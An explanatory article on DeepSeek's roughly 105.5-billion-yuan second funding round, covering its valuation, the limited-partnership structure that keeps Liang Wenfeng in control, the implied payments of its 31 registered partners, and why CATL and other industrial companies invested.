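# Why power, chip, device and platform companies invested in DeepSeek's second funding round

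## DeepSeek and the terms of its second funding round

DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, develops large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants. It publishes them with open weights, so anyone may download and run them. Press reports in October 2026 said DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly US$16 billion, in its second sale of shares to outside investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* ranks it as the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI firm. Besides the expected investment funds, the buyers were an odd mix of a battery maker, chip companies, two state telecom operators, internet platforms, and makers of phones, appliances and cars. What they could gain depends first on how much of DeepSeek the round offered them, at what price and with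 which rights.

### The first outside money

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, made his money in finance. DeepSeek started in 2023 as the AI unit of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026). It became famous worldwide in early 2025 with its R1 model. High-Flyer paid all of DeepSeek's bills for the first three years, and in 2024 Liang told an interviewer that DeepSeek had no short-term plan to raise money.

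According to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), two things had changed that by the spring of 2026. Larger companies were hiring away DeepSeek's researchers. The April technical report on its V4 model listed nearly 300 names, ten of them marked with an asterisk because they had left. Staff held share options, but without outside investors there was no market price for valuing them. DeepSeek was also starting to build its own computing facilities, which High-Flyer would have struggled to fund alone. Selling shares raised cash and established a price for the options.

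The first round closed on 16 June 2026 and raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang personally supplied about 20 billion of it, Tencent about 10 billion and the group around the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

Reports disagree on what this made DeepSeek worth, partly because a valuation can be quoted in two ways. A pre-money valuation is the value that buyer and seller put on the company before the new cash arrives, and a post-money valuation adds the cash. A company worth 100 before it raises 25 is worth 125 post-money, and the new investors own a fifth of it. For June, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) gives about 400 billion yuan post-money. 动察Beating gives about 350 billion pre-money and nearly 400 billion post-money, while 陈 gives about 338 billion after the round.

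The company register provides a rough check on the reported valuations. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, paid about 0.98 billion yuan and held 0.28% of DeepSeek in the July register. If it paid the same price per share as the other investors, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan, including the new money. That supports the lower reported valuations, though the gap with the higher ones would narrow if shares for Liang's own 20 billion yuan, or for a new staff option pool, were not yet on the register.

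### From July to November

Talks on a second round began in mid-July, a month after the first closed. *China's DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who said the first round had admitted only a few selected backers and others still wanted to invest. The valuation under discussion was about US$70 billion pre-money, or roughly 480 billion yuan.

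Sources disagree about the round's initial fundraising target. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, says it was 50 billion yuan. 动察Beating says it was at least 10 billion and dates the 50 billion target to August. The smaller figure has better support because 林 (2026) reported it on 24 July, during the talks, in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*.

In late July, DeepSeek told several investors that it was postponing the agreements they expected to sign within days. The contents of a nearly four-hour meeting between Liang and investors had leaked, and Liang reportedly wanted a quieter process. Talks resumed in early August at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, but some of the prospective investors from July never heard about it.

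Also in August, Liang set up Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that now holds the second-round investors' money. DoNews' *梁文锋在杭州成立企业管理咨询合伙企业* reported the partnership on 10 September, when its only partners were Liang and a company of his.

The price then stayed the same while the round kept growing. Commitments had reached at least 80 billion yuan by 6 October, and on 22 October Bloomberg reported that the round had closed at about 100 billion. On 30 October The Information, a US technology news site, published more details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. According to 金融界's summary of that report, *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), nearly 30 investors had paid 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The same report attributed the larger target partly to rising chip prices.

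On 19 November Chinese media found in the company register that Chengyan had become a shareholder of DeepSeek and that 31 legal entities had joined Chengyan. One group may account for several of these registered partners. CATL, for example, invested through three funds. Some partners are industrial investors, which are companies that mainly make goods or run services, or funds tied to such companies. Others are financial investors, whose main business is investing. Both categories include state investors, which the Chinese state controls.

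### What is on record, and whether the price adds up

DeepSeek has confirmed neither the amount nor the valuation. In August it did not answer questions about the round, and Yicai Global wrote on 20 November that the company had still not disclosed the sum. The only official source is the register, which records shares but not prices.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's registered capital before the round | 16.447 million yuan | Company register |
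| Registered capital after the round | 19.919 million yuan | Company register |
| Chengyan's share of DeepSeek | 17.265% | Company register |
| Money raised | 105.5 billion yuan | Press reports |
| Pre-money valuation | 500 billion yuan | Press reports |
| Post-money valuation | 615.5 billion yuan | Press reports |
| Post-money valuation implied by the new shares and the money raised | about 605 billion yuan | Calculation |

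Registered capital is a nominal sum that determines each owner's share of a company. Buyers of new shares can pay far more than the nominal amount, and here they paid roughly 30,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital. Neither that nominal amount nor the 3.439 billion yuan of partners' contributions registered for Chengyan is the size of the round.

The nominal figures still give proportions. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reports a capital increase, taken from the official register, that makes new shares 17.43% of DeepSeek. If those shares cost 105.5 billion yuan, the whole company is worth about 605 billion and the older shares about 500 billion, which is the pre-money valuation the press had reported since August. Tencent's reported 10 billion for its 9.5653% of Chengyan leads to the same 605 billion. The press figures came out before the register change did, so their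 agreement with it is decent evidence that the leaked total is right, though DeepSeek has not commented.

The 615.5 billion figure is 10 billion higher than the sum of 500 and 105.5. It may include something the other figures leave out, or it may be an error. The difference is under 2%, too small to change any investor's calculation.

Chengyan took 3,438,974 yuan of the new registered capital, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026), but the total increase was 3,471,211 yuan. Someone outside Chengyan therefore received shares worth about 1 billion yuan at the round's price. The National AI Industry Investment Fund is an obvious candidate because it already held DeepSeek shares directly and in August was considering a further investment, as *DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (邹, 2026) reported.

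### Money at stake, but no vote

Second-round investors hold their stakes in DeepSeek indirectly, through Chengyan, which owns 17.265% of the company. An investor's look-through stake in DeepSeek is its share of Chengyan multiplied by 17.265%. A partner with 10% of Chengyan, for example, has a look-through stake of about 1.73%, worth some 10 billion yuan at the round's price.

Some of the money comes through a further layer of investors, because several registered partners are funds with investors of their own. In *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, 杨 (2026) counted 13 listed companies behind one fund, including a bubble tea chain and a mining group.

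Chengyan's legal form matters more than its size because it lets Liang keep control while outside investors supply money. Chengyan is a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the partnership and votes any shares the partnership holds. Limited partners supply money and share in the proceeds but don't run it. Chengyan's general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang. When the investors came in, Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% and Liang gave up his direct place in the partnership. He kept control because the general partner has it regardless of how much it contributes. The June investors had entered through a sister partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, which has the same general partner.

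Liang's share of the votes is therefore much larger than his share of the company. IT之家 reports an estimate that he owns about 67.42% of DeepSeek after the second round, counting direct and indirect holdings. 宋 (2026), in *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？*, cites a share-placement document from another company's stock market listing, which put the votes under Liang's control after the first round at 99.7207%. If the older holdings did not change, adding Chengyan lowers that figure to about 99.6%. Second-round investors have no vote, according to press reports of the terms cited by 郭 (2026) in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

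The National AI Industry Investment Fund got different terms in June: it bought shares directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights. Its stake is well under 1%, too small to outvote anyone, so the voting rights are worth more as a sign of status or a way to observe the company than as a source of power.

The first-round investors received privileged financial information and priority in later rounds instead of votes. A person close to the deal told 杨 that funds from the first round had priority for places in the second. Second-round participants, however, saw little material about the company. Some asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was nothing to negotiate. At least one state-owned investor stayed out because its own policy ruled out investing through such a structure.

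These terms narrow the possible motives. A company could buy a claim on the future value of DeepSeek's shares in this round, but it could not buy power over DeepSeek's research, prices or choice of suppliers at any price. It could also hope that a large investment would make DeepSeek a friendlier customer, supplier or partner, but any such benefit would have to come from a separate contract or from goodwill, because the shares give no means of enforcing it.

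### When investors may sell

The first round had a five-year lock-up, during which investors may not sell their shares. The state AI fund was the only reported exception. Such a term is unusual for a start-up; investors trade shares in private companies such as ByteDance and OpenAI quite actively. People close to Liang described the lock-up to The Information as a way to filter out anyone looking for a quick exit.

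A second exception, for an earlier stock market listing, seems to have entered the talks later. By late August DeepSeek was preparing to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, which made a five-year lock-up awkward. A participating investor told 邹 that the second-round lock-up might shrink to three years, and that after a listing the shares would trade under the exchange's rules. First-round investors were negotiating matching changes to their contracts. Neither DeepSeek nor any investor has published the signed terms, and in October 动察Beating still gave 2031 as the end of the first-round lock-up.

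The five-year term probably does not bind the second-round investors, but they still cannot sell quickly. Under the Chinese securities regulator's rules, anyone who acquires shares in the 12 months before a company applies to list must hold them for 36 months from the date of acquisition. If DeepSeek applies at the end of 2026, as it reportedly plans to, second-round investors would have to hold their shares until late 2029, regardless of their contract terms. The rule would also apply to the June investors until mid-2029, though their five-year term lasts longer unless they have renegotiated it.

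## The 31 registered partners and what each paid

The company register lists every partner's share of Chengyan to four decimal places, but no prices. If all the partners bought on the same terms, one known payment is enough to work out the rest. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, is the natural choice because its payment is consistently reported in the press as 10 billion yuan and no registered partner has a larger share.

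### From shares to payments

Tencent paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of Chengyan. At that rate, each percentage point cost about 1.045 billion yuan, and Chengyan took in about 104.5 billion in total.

The reported total for the round is 105.5 billion yuan, 1 billion more than the 31 partners' total. 智东西, citing The Information, reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is not one of the 31, invested another 1 billion yuan. That accounts for the difference, so the fund almost certainly bought the new shares that went to someone outside Chengyan.

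China Mobile, the larger of the two state telecom operators in the round, holds 7.6522% of Chengyan. That works out to about 8 billion yuan and an indirect stake of 1.3% in DeepSeek. The carmaker Geely holds 0.9565%, which works out to about 1 billion yuan and less than 0.2% of DeepSeek.

Payments calculated from Chengyan's registered capital would be far lower. Tencent's 9.5653% share of that capital is 329 million yuan, about a thirtieth of what Tencent reportedly paid. The registered capital is almost exactly 1,000 times the nominal amount that Chengyan subscribed in DeepSeek, which suggests that someone scaled that amount up.

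### The full list

The shares below come from the register, as 智东西 published them. The payments and look-through stakes are calculations; DeepSeek has not disclosed them, and they are not in the register. 智东西 gives only "more than 3.3%" for the fund of Shixi Capital, a chip investment firm, so the 3.3476% here is 100% minus the other partners' shares.

| Field | Registered partner | Investor behind it | Share of Chengyan | Implied payment (billion yuan) | Look-through stake in DeepSeek |
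| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan | CATL | 4.9198% | 5.14 | 0.85% |
| Power | Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | CATL | 4.4410% | 4.64 | 0.77% |
| Power | Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | CATL | 0.2045% | 0.21 | 0.04% |
| Power total | 3 partners | | 9.5653% | 10.00 | 1.65% |
| Chips | Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 | Shixi Capital | 3.3476% | 3.50 | 0.58% |
| Chips | Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui | China Fortune-Tech Capital (SMIC) | 1.5974% | 1.67 | 0.28% |
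| Chips | GigaDevice | GigaDevice | 1.4348% | 1.50 | 0.25% |
| Chips total | 3 partners | | 6.3798% | 6.67 | 1.10% |
| Telecom | China Mobile Investment Holdings | China Mobile | 7.6522% | 8.00 | 1.32% |
| Telecom | China Telecom | China Telecom | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
| Telecom total | 2 partners | | 10.5218% | 11.00 | 1.82% |
| Devices and vehicles | vivo Mobile Communication | vivo | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
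| Devices and vehicles | Midea Investment | Midea | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
| Devices and vehicles | Lizhen Precision (Kunshan) | Luxshare | 2.7739% | 2.90 | 0.48% |
| Devices and vehicles | Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment | Geely | 0.9565% | 1.00 | 0.17% |
| Devices and vehicles total | 4 partners | | 9.4696% | 9.90 | 1.63% |
| Platforms | Shanghai Hengxiu | Tencent | 9.5653% | 10.00 | 1.65% |
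| Platforms | Meituan Longzhu | Meituan | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
| Platforms | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | NetEase | 2.3913% | 2.50 | 0.41% |
| Platforms | Shanghai Kehui | Trip.com | 1.4348% | 1.50 | 0.25% |
| Platforms | Xingyin Information Technology | Xiaohongshu | 0.9565% | 1.00 | 0.17% |
| Platforms total | 5 partners | | 17.2175% | 18.00 | 2.97% |
| Financial | CITIC Securities Investment | CITIC Securities | 7.6522% | 8.00 | 1.32% |
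| Financial | Tianjin Lisi Xingshen | Monolith | 7.1740% | 7.50 | 1.24% |
| Financial | Qingdao Chengxin Zhida | China Life | 4.7826% | 5.00 | 0.83% |
| Financial | Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui | CPE Yuanfeng | 3.3479% | 3.50 | 0.58% |
| Financial | Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng | Loyal Valley Capital | 3.3479% | 3.50 | 0.58% |
| Financial | Boyu Xiaohe | Boyu Capital | 3.3479% | 3.50 | 0.58% |
| Financial | Shixiang Shangshi (Tianjin) | Shixiang Capital | 3.3479% | 3.50 | 0.58% |
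| Financial | Tianjin Yuncheng | IDG Capital | 3.3236% | 3.47 | 0.57% |
| Financial | Tianjin Gaorong Changying | Gaorong Capital | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
| Financial | Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu | Legend Capital | 2.8696% | 3.00 | 0.50% |
| Financial | Hengdian Baihui | Hengdian Capital | 1.4348% | 1.50 | 0.25% |
| Financial | Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing | Hongzhuo Capital | 1.4348% | 1.50 | 0.25% |
| Financial | CICC HBIS (Hebei) Development Fund | CICC | 1.4348% | 1.50 | 0.25% |
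| Financial | CICC Pucheng Investment | CICC | 0.4783% | 0.50 | 0.08% |
| Financial total | 14 partners | | 46.8459% | 48.97 | 8.09% |
| All | 31 partners | | 99.9999% | 104.54 | 17.265% |

The missing 0.0001% belongs to Liang's company Chengce, the general partner.

### How well the calculated payments hold up

Of the 31 calculated payments, 25 are within a million yuan of a multiple of half a billion, and CATL's three uneven payments add up to 10 billion. A wrong starting figure would probably not produce such round numbers. If Tencent had paid 9 billion, for instance, the same calculation would give 7.2 billion for China Mobile and 2.7 billion for Meituan.

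Several payments also match amounts reported in the press. According to 智东西's summary, The Information reported that the venture firm Monolith invested 7.5 billion yuan and the private equity firm Boyu 3.5 billion. It put IDG Capital's total over both rounds at 6.5 billion. IDG reportedly invested about 3 billion in June, which leaves about 3.5 billion for the second round, close to the calculated 3.47 billion. The Information also reported that the smaller industrial companies it named paid 1 to 3 billion each, and large state institutions 2 to 8 billion. The investment bank CICC fits the low end of the range for state institutions if its two vehicles are counted together.

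Those press figures come from the same source as the 105.5 billion total, so one error could make them all wrong. Monolith's fund provides a more independent check. 大河财立方's *知乎间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the fund has a registered capital of 7.52 billion yuan. An investment fund's registered capital is normally the money its investors have committed, and here it is only 20 million yuan above the calculated payment. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site with money in the fund, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that the fund was acquiring a low single-digit percentage of DeepSeek, which is consistent with the calculated 1.24%.

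The payment figures are probably right to within a few per cent. They are the amounts due to Chengyan, and people who invested through a fund may have paid fees on top. Chinese companies register the capital that shareholders have promised, so the register alone does not prove that all the cash has arrived, though 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) describes the round as closed.

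### Fewer investors than names

The 31 registered partners represent 28 investor groups. CATL invested through three funds, and 金融界 attributes their combined 10 billion yuan jointly to the company and its chairman, Zeng Yuqun. CICC invested through an investment subsidiary and a fund that also carries the name of HBIS, a steelmaker. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which is not a partner in Chengyan, brings the total to 29, consistent with the "nearly 30" investors in press reports.

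One could reasonably count 27 groups instead. GigaDevice, which designs memory chips, founded Shixi Capital with an investment team in 2015 (何, 2026, *朱一明，投了梁文锋*). Zhu Yiming controls GigaDevice. Shixi has made more than 70 investments, mainly in chip design, materials and manufacturing supplies, so its fund belongs with the chip companies here. The two partners paid a total of 5 billion yuan. The headline of 投中网's September article, *朱一明做VC，给DeepSeek准备了50亿* (2026), gives the same sum as the amount Zhu had ready for DeepSeek. It does not split the money between the two partners, so the match may be a coincidence.

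The companies invested through different kinds of legal entities. China Telecom, GigaDevice and the main company of the phone maker vivo are registered under their own names. NetEase used a company in its Leihuo games business, and Luxshare, a contract manufacturer of electronics, used a manufacturing company in Kunshan. The travel site Trip.com used a company that it controls through contracts but doesn't own, a common arrangement among Chinese internet companies with foreign listings. The food delivery company Meituan and the appliance maker Midea used investment arms.

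### How much came from industry

Industrial investors supplied about 53% of Chengyan's money, or 55.6 billion yuan, for a look-through stake of 9.2% in DeepSeek. Platform companies were the largest industrial group, at 18 billion, and Tencent paid more than half of that. Telecom operators came next with 11 billion, and chip investors put in the least, 6.7 billion. Tencent, CATL and China Mobile together paid half of the industrial total. The other 12 industrial investors paid between 1 billion and 3.5 billion each.

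The 53% industrial share depends on some debatable classifications. Investment firms run two of the three chip vehicles, Shixi's fund and the one from China Fortune-Tech Capital, a firm tied to the chip manufacturer SMIC. Counting both as financial investors lowers the industrial share to 48%. But Hengdian Capital belongs to a conglomerate that makes magnets and runs film studios, and counting it and the CICC–HBIS fund as industrial investors raises the share to 56%. The industrial share is about half in each case, but whether it is a majority depends on the classification.

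The 53% figure probably understates industry's share, because some industrial money is counted in the financial group. 杨 reports that some industrial companies, even after getting a place in the round, first had to join a fund run by an investment firm.

Industrial companies' share of the outside money fell in the second round, although their number rose from four to 15 and they came from a wider range of businesses. In the first round, in June, outside investors supplied about 31 billion yuan, by the figures in 动察Beating. Tencent, CATL, NetEase and the online retailer JD.com provided about 21 billion of it, roughly two-thirds. 红星资本局 contrasts the second round's mix with a first round dominated by financial capital, but the reported amounts support that only if Liang's own 20 billion yuan counts as financial money. An explanation of the second round thus has to cover many medium-sized investments,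 mostly by companies that had not taken part four months earlier.

### Returning investors own more than the table suggests

The look-through stakes in the table cover only the second round. Seven of the 28 groups also hold shares from the first round in June, through the partnership Chengli: Tencent, CATL, NetEase, Monolith, IDG Capital, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang Capital.

Their older stakes shrank when DeepSeek issued new shares. Chengli's stake fell from 8.52% in July to about 7.0%. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) reports that Monolith's first-round fund owns 9.70% of Chengli, so the fund now indirectly holds about 0.7% of DeepSeek. That fund and Monolith's second-round fund together hold about 1.9%.

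At the same ratio of money to shares, Tencent's reported 10 billion in June would have bought about another 2.3%, for a total of about 3.9%. CATL's total comes to roughly 2.8%. These estimates are rougher than those in the table because the June payments are round press figures. They still show that Tencent owns more than CATL, though the two look equal in the November register. Tencent invested twice as much as CATL at the lower first-round price.

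The returning investors responded differently to the higher price. Monolith raised its investment from about 3 billion to 7.5 billion yuan, and Loyal Valley and Shixiang each raised theirs from about 1.5 billion to 3.5 billion. Tencent again invested 10 billion, while NetEase reduced its investment from about 3 billion to 2.5 billion.

In mid-October, people involved in the deal expected old and new investors to contribute about half each, according to a Caijing magazine report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026). The register suggests that newcomers contributed more than that, since the seven returning groups and the state AI fund account for about 41.5 billion of the 105.5 billion, or 39%.

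### Large companies missing from the register

None of the 31 partners is registered under the name of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Baidu, Xiaomi, the carmaker BYD or China Unicom, the third of China's big state telecom operators.

Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, stayed out of the round. All three develop models that compete with DeepSeek's, but competition alone cannot explain their absence, because Tencent also develops models and is the largest outside investor. Huawei is absent too. 动察Beating reports that DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, so a company can evidently become a major DeepSeek supplier without a visible shareholding.

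JD.com invested about 3 billion yuan in June, but it is the only first-round investor with no identifiable money in the second round, based on a comparison of the register with the first-round list in 财经's *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*. No source gives its reason.

Two investors reported in the press are also not registered under their own names. The Information listed the memory maker CXMT, which Zhu Yiming chairs, among the investors, and in September 投中网 relayed reports that a state investment platform from the city of Hefei would take part. Each may have dropped out or invested through one of the funds.

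A fund's name on the partner list can hide who invested through it. In the first round, Monolith's fund appeared as a single name on Chengli's list of partners. Its backers drew attention in July, when two listed companies disclosed that they had invested in DeepSeek through it. Korrun had put in 40 million yuan for 0.0114% of DeepSeek, and By-Health, which makes dietary supplements, had put in 130 million yuan for about 0.04%. 叶 then examined the fund's partners and found investment vehicles of the Zhejiang and Beijing authorities, a Shanghai newspaper group and the broker Huatai Securities, among others.

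Monolith's second-round fund is much the same. Besides Zhihu, 杨 names the video site Bilibili, the games company Perfect World and the AI chip designer MetaX. In the table, all of their money counts as financial. A platform company or chipmaker can therefore have a stake in DeepSeek without adding to its group's total.

Not every hidden investor can be matched to a registered partner. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱，16.5亿元，来自一桌浙江实业家* describes a group of Zhejiang industrialists who pooled 1.65 billion yuan. No payment in the table is exactly 1.65 billion. Hengdian Capital's fund, which paid 1.5 billion, is a possible match because Hengdian is a Zhejiang group and a fund can raise more than it invests, but the amounts do not confirm it.

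Some of these investors may become harder to trace. 凤凰网科技 reports that the brokers preparing DeepSeek's listing asked certain funds set up only to buy DeepSeek shares to register instead as blind pools, which raise money without naming in advance the company they will invest in. The aim was to keep DeepSeek under China's limit of 200 shareholders, a count that can include a single-purpose fund's own investors.

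## The case that CATL is investing in a future buyer of power equipment

CATL is the world's largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries, a business that doesn't require a stake in a language-model company. It invested 10 billion yuan, as much as Tencent, which is easier to explain if DeepSeek will need a lot of electrical equipment. AI data centres, which house the chips that train and run models, use enormous amounts of power. CATL has said that energy limits computing and that it is exploring power supply for data centres.

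Commentators made this argument before the first round closed. In early June, 象先志's *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* (2026) argued that competition in AI was shifting from access to chips to access to electricity. Li (2026), in *CATL redraws AI ambitions with DeepSeek, VNET and an energy-first strategy*, placed CATL at the "energy layer" of AI computing. 字母榜's *梁文锋雪中送炭曾毓群* (2026) reports that, in the same month as the first round, CATL's chairman, Zeng Yuqun, told the Summer Davos meeting that he wanted capacity to make more than 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of sodium batteries within three to five years, and talked about using them in AI data centres.

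### What an AI data centre needs from a battery company

Thousands of chips training a model calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so a site's power draw can drop and jump back within seconds. These large swings strain generators and can disturb the local grid. A battery evens out the load by charging during the dips and discharging during the peaks. It has to deliver a lot of power very quickly, but only briefly, so it doesn't need to store much energy.

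Backup needs somewhat more. A power cut would crash the servers almost at once, and diesel generators take time to start, so batteries carry the load in between. At a site that draws 1 gigawatt, 15 minutes of backup takes 0.25 GWh of batteries. (One GWh is a million kilowatt-hours.)

The big battery orders come from storing wind and solar power, because the storage has to last for hours. Four hours at 1 gigawatt is 4 GWh, 16 times as much as the backup. Chinese policy encourages the use of this power. According to 字母榜, four government departments set a target for new data centres at the national computing hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. A data centre has to keep running when the wind drops, so it needs power from storage or the grid. But operators may also be able to meet such a target by buying green certificates, which require no batteries,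 so the policy does not necessarily lead to orders for CATL.

Data centres also lose some power as heat each time they convert it between alternating and direct current. The grid supplies alternating current, while batteries and chips use direct current. In a conventional data centre, the backup system converts grid power to direct current for its batteries and back to alternating current for distribution, and each server's power supply then converts it to direct current again. A high-voltage direct-current system converts grid power once, near where it enters the data centre, and connects the batteries to the same line. If two of the avoided conversions were each 97% efficient, removing them would save about 6% of the power, or about 60 megawatts at a 1-gigawatt site.

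Higher voltage also cuts losses in the cables. Going from 400 to 800 volts halves the current needed to deliver the same power, and because the heat lost in a cable rises with the square of the current, the loss in the same cable falls by three-quarters. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others have published an 800-volt specification through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. The move to 800 volts gives equipment makers a chance to win customers who are replacing older designs.

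### CATL's other data-centre deals

CATL has bought stakes in companies that fit this plan in 2026. It agreed to pay about 4.1 billion yuan, partly in shares, for 49% of the controlling shareholder of Zhongheng Electric. Zhongheng makes direct-current supply systems for data centres and, by 字母榜's figures, had the largest share of the Chinese market for AI computing centres in 2025, at about 31%. 财新's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu among Zhongheng's customers and reports that CATL and Zhongheng also signed a cooperation agreement covering computing infrastructure.

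In the second deal, an investor affiliated with CATL bought roughly 38.1% of VNET, a data-centre operator, for about US$942 million, or 6.4 billion yuan. The purchase was completed in September. VNET (2026) described the link as a convergence of new energy and AI infrastructure. VNET had 1,007 megawatts of wholesale data-centre capacity in service at the end of June, and the two sides have proposed building gigawatt-scale sites that combine computing and power supply. CATL could then discuss how much energy storage a site needs while the site is still being planned.

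DeepSeek could become a customer at the end of this chain if it owns its data centres, because it could then choose the battery supplier itself. A model company that rents space leaves most decisions about power equipment to its landlord. DeepSeek has been recruiting for its own data centres, including in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The region has plentiful wind power and is one of China's national computing hubs.

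CATL has also invested in its customers before. 降噪NoNoise's *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达* (2026) lists holdings in carmakers including Avatr, BAIC's electric-vehicle business, Zeekr and Chery. It argues that such stakes brought CATL into the design of new cars earlier and made switching to another battery supplier more expensive. It compares this with Nvidia's investments in AI companies that need its chips.

The case has a gap, because DeepSeek has made no publicly known promise to buy from CATL. Suppliers got such promises in two similar deals. After Nvidia and Microsoft invested US$15 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic committed to using computing built on Nvidia's chips. And when lithium was expensive, CATL itself offered carmakers cheaper lithium for some of their batteries if they bought about 80% of their batteries from CATL. CATL's shares in DeepSeek also carry no vote that it could use to obtain a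 promise.

### What the battery orders would be worth

字母榜 divided CATL's third-quarter net profit by the quantity of batteries it sold and got a crude average of about 82 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A 1-gigawatt site with four hours of storage needs 4 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, so at that rate CATL would make a one-time profit of about 328 million yuan. That is about a day and a half of CATL's profit in the third quarter, when it earned some 230 million yuan a day.

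By comparison, a 10% yearly return on a 10-billion-yuan shareholding is 1 billion yuan in the first year. To make the same amount from batteries, CATL would have to supply about 12.2 GWh every year, enough for three such sites.

| Battery order | Storage | One-off profit at 82 yuan per kWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SenseTime's computing centre in Lingang, Shanghai | 0.036 GWh | 2.9 million yuan |
| 15 minutes of backup for a 1-gigawatt site | 0.25 GWh | 20.5 million yuan |
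| Four hours for a site with 160,000 AI chips | 1.28 GWh | 105 million yuan |
| Four hours for a 1-gigawatt site | 4 GWh | 328 million yuan |
| Order needed to earn 1 billion yuan | 12.2 GWh | 1 billion yuan |

The Lingang system exists, and CATL helped to build it. The third row is an estimate for the Huawei-chip data centre that DeepSeek reportedly plans. The data centre would draw 320 megawatts, assuming about 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of servers, networking and cooling. One gigawatt is therefore a high figure for a DeepSeek site, at least for now.

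The calculation leaves out several things that would strengthen the case. The 82 yuan is an average for all of CATL's batteries, most of which go into vehicles, and data-centre systems could earn more. The average was above 100 yuan a year earlier, but it was pulled down in the third quarter when CATL delivered a batch of storage batteries under old contracts with low fixed prices. The calculation also excludes power-conversion equipment, maintenance, replacement batteries and any customers who might choose CATL because DeepSeek did.

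Other omissions weaken the case. The investment deserves credit only for orders that CATL would not have won anyway, and CATL already had 30.4% of the world market for storage batteries in 2025. If the shareholding raised its chance of winning a 1-gigawatt site from 30% to 60%, the expected gain would be 98 million yuan, less than a third of the full 328 million. CATL's factories were also running at about 95% of capacity in the first half of 2026, so unless it builds more, a large order from DeepSeek would partly displace sales to other customers.

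The 10% return is also an assumption. DeepSeek's shares might do much better or lose most of their value, and CATL's side can't sell them for years. But no reasonable change to battery margins would close the gap. If the profit per kilowatt-hour doubled to 164 yuan, CATL would still earn only 656 million yuan once from a 1-gigawatt site, compared with 1 billion a year from the assumed return. If the whole 10 billion yuan were CATL's money, sales to DeepSeek alone could not justify the investment.

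### Most of the money isn't CATL's

CATL described the two larger of its three funds, Yiyuan and Shenyuan, in stock exchange filings on 15 September. Neither filing mentions DeepSeek. The company register links the funds to DeepSeek because it later listed both as partners in Chengyan.

| Billion yuan | Yiyuan | Shenyuan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total commitments | 5.768 | 4.900 |
| From CATL's side | 1.12 (19.4%) | 0.50 (10.2%) |
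| From Zeng Yuqun's own company | 4.48 (77.7%) | none |
| From the fund manager | 0.168 (2.9%) | 0.00001 |
| From other investors | none | 4.40 (89.8%) |
| Implied payment for DeepSeek | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| CATL side's part of that payment | 1.00 | 0.47 |

The last row assumes that each backer shares in the DeepSeek purchase in proportion to its commitment. On that basis, CATL's side paid about 1.47 billion of the 10 billion yuan, or 15%. The third fund, Zeyuan, paid about 0.21 billion and also has several contributors, according to 巨潮WAVE's *成为 DeepSeek 的股东有什么好处* (2026). Counting all of Zeyuan as CATL's would raise the share to 17%. A CATL subsidiary's 45% stake in the firm that manages the two large funds adds less than another percentage point.

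So the listed company indirectly owns roughly 0.25% of DeepSeek, compared with the 1.65% that the register seems to show. Zeng personally supplied about 4.0 billion yuan through Xiamen Ruiting, an investment company he wholly owns. The outside investors in Shenyuan supplied about 4.2 billion. The data-centre operator Range Intelligent Computing and an arm of Zijin Mining each committed 1 billion to the fund, and Lens Technology, which makes glass for phones, committed 0.2 billion.

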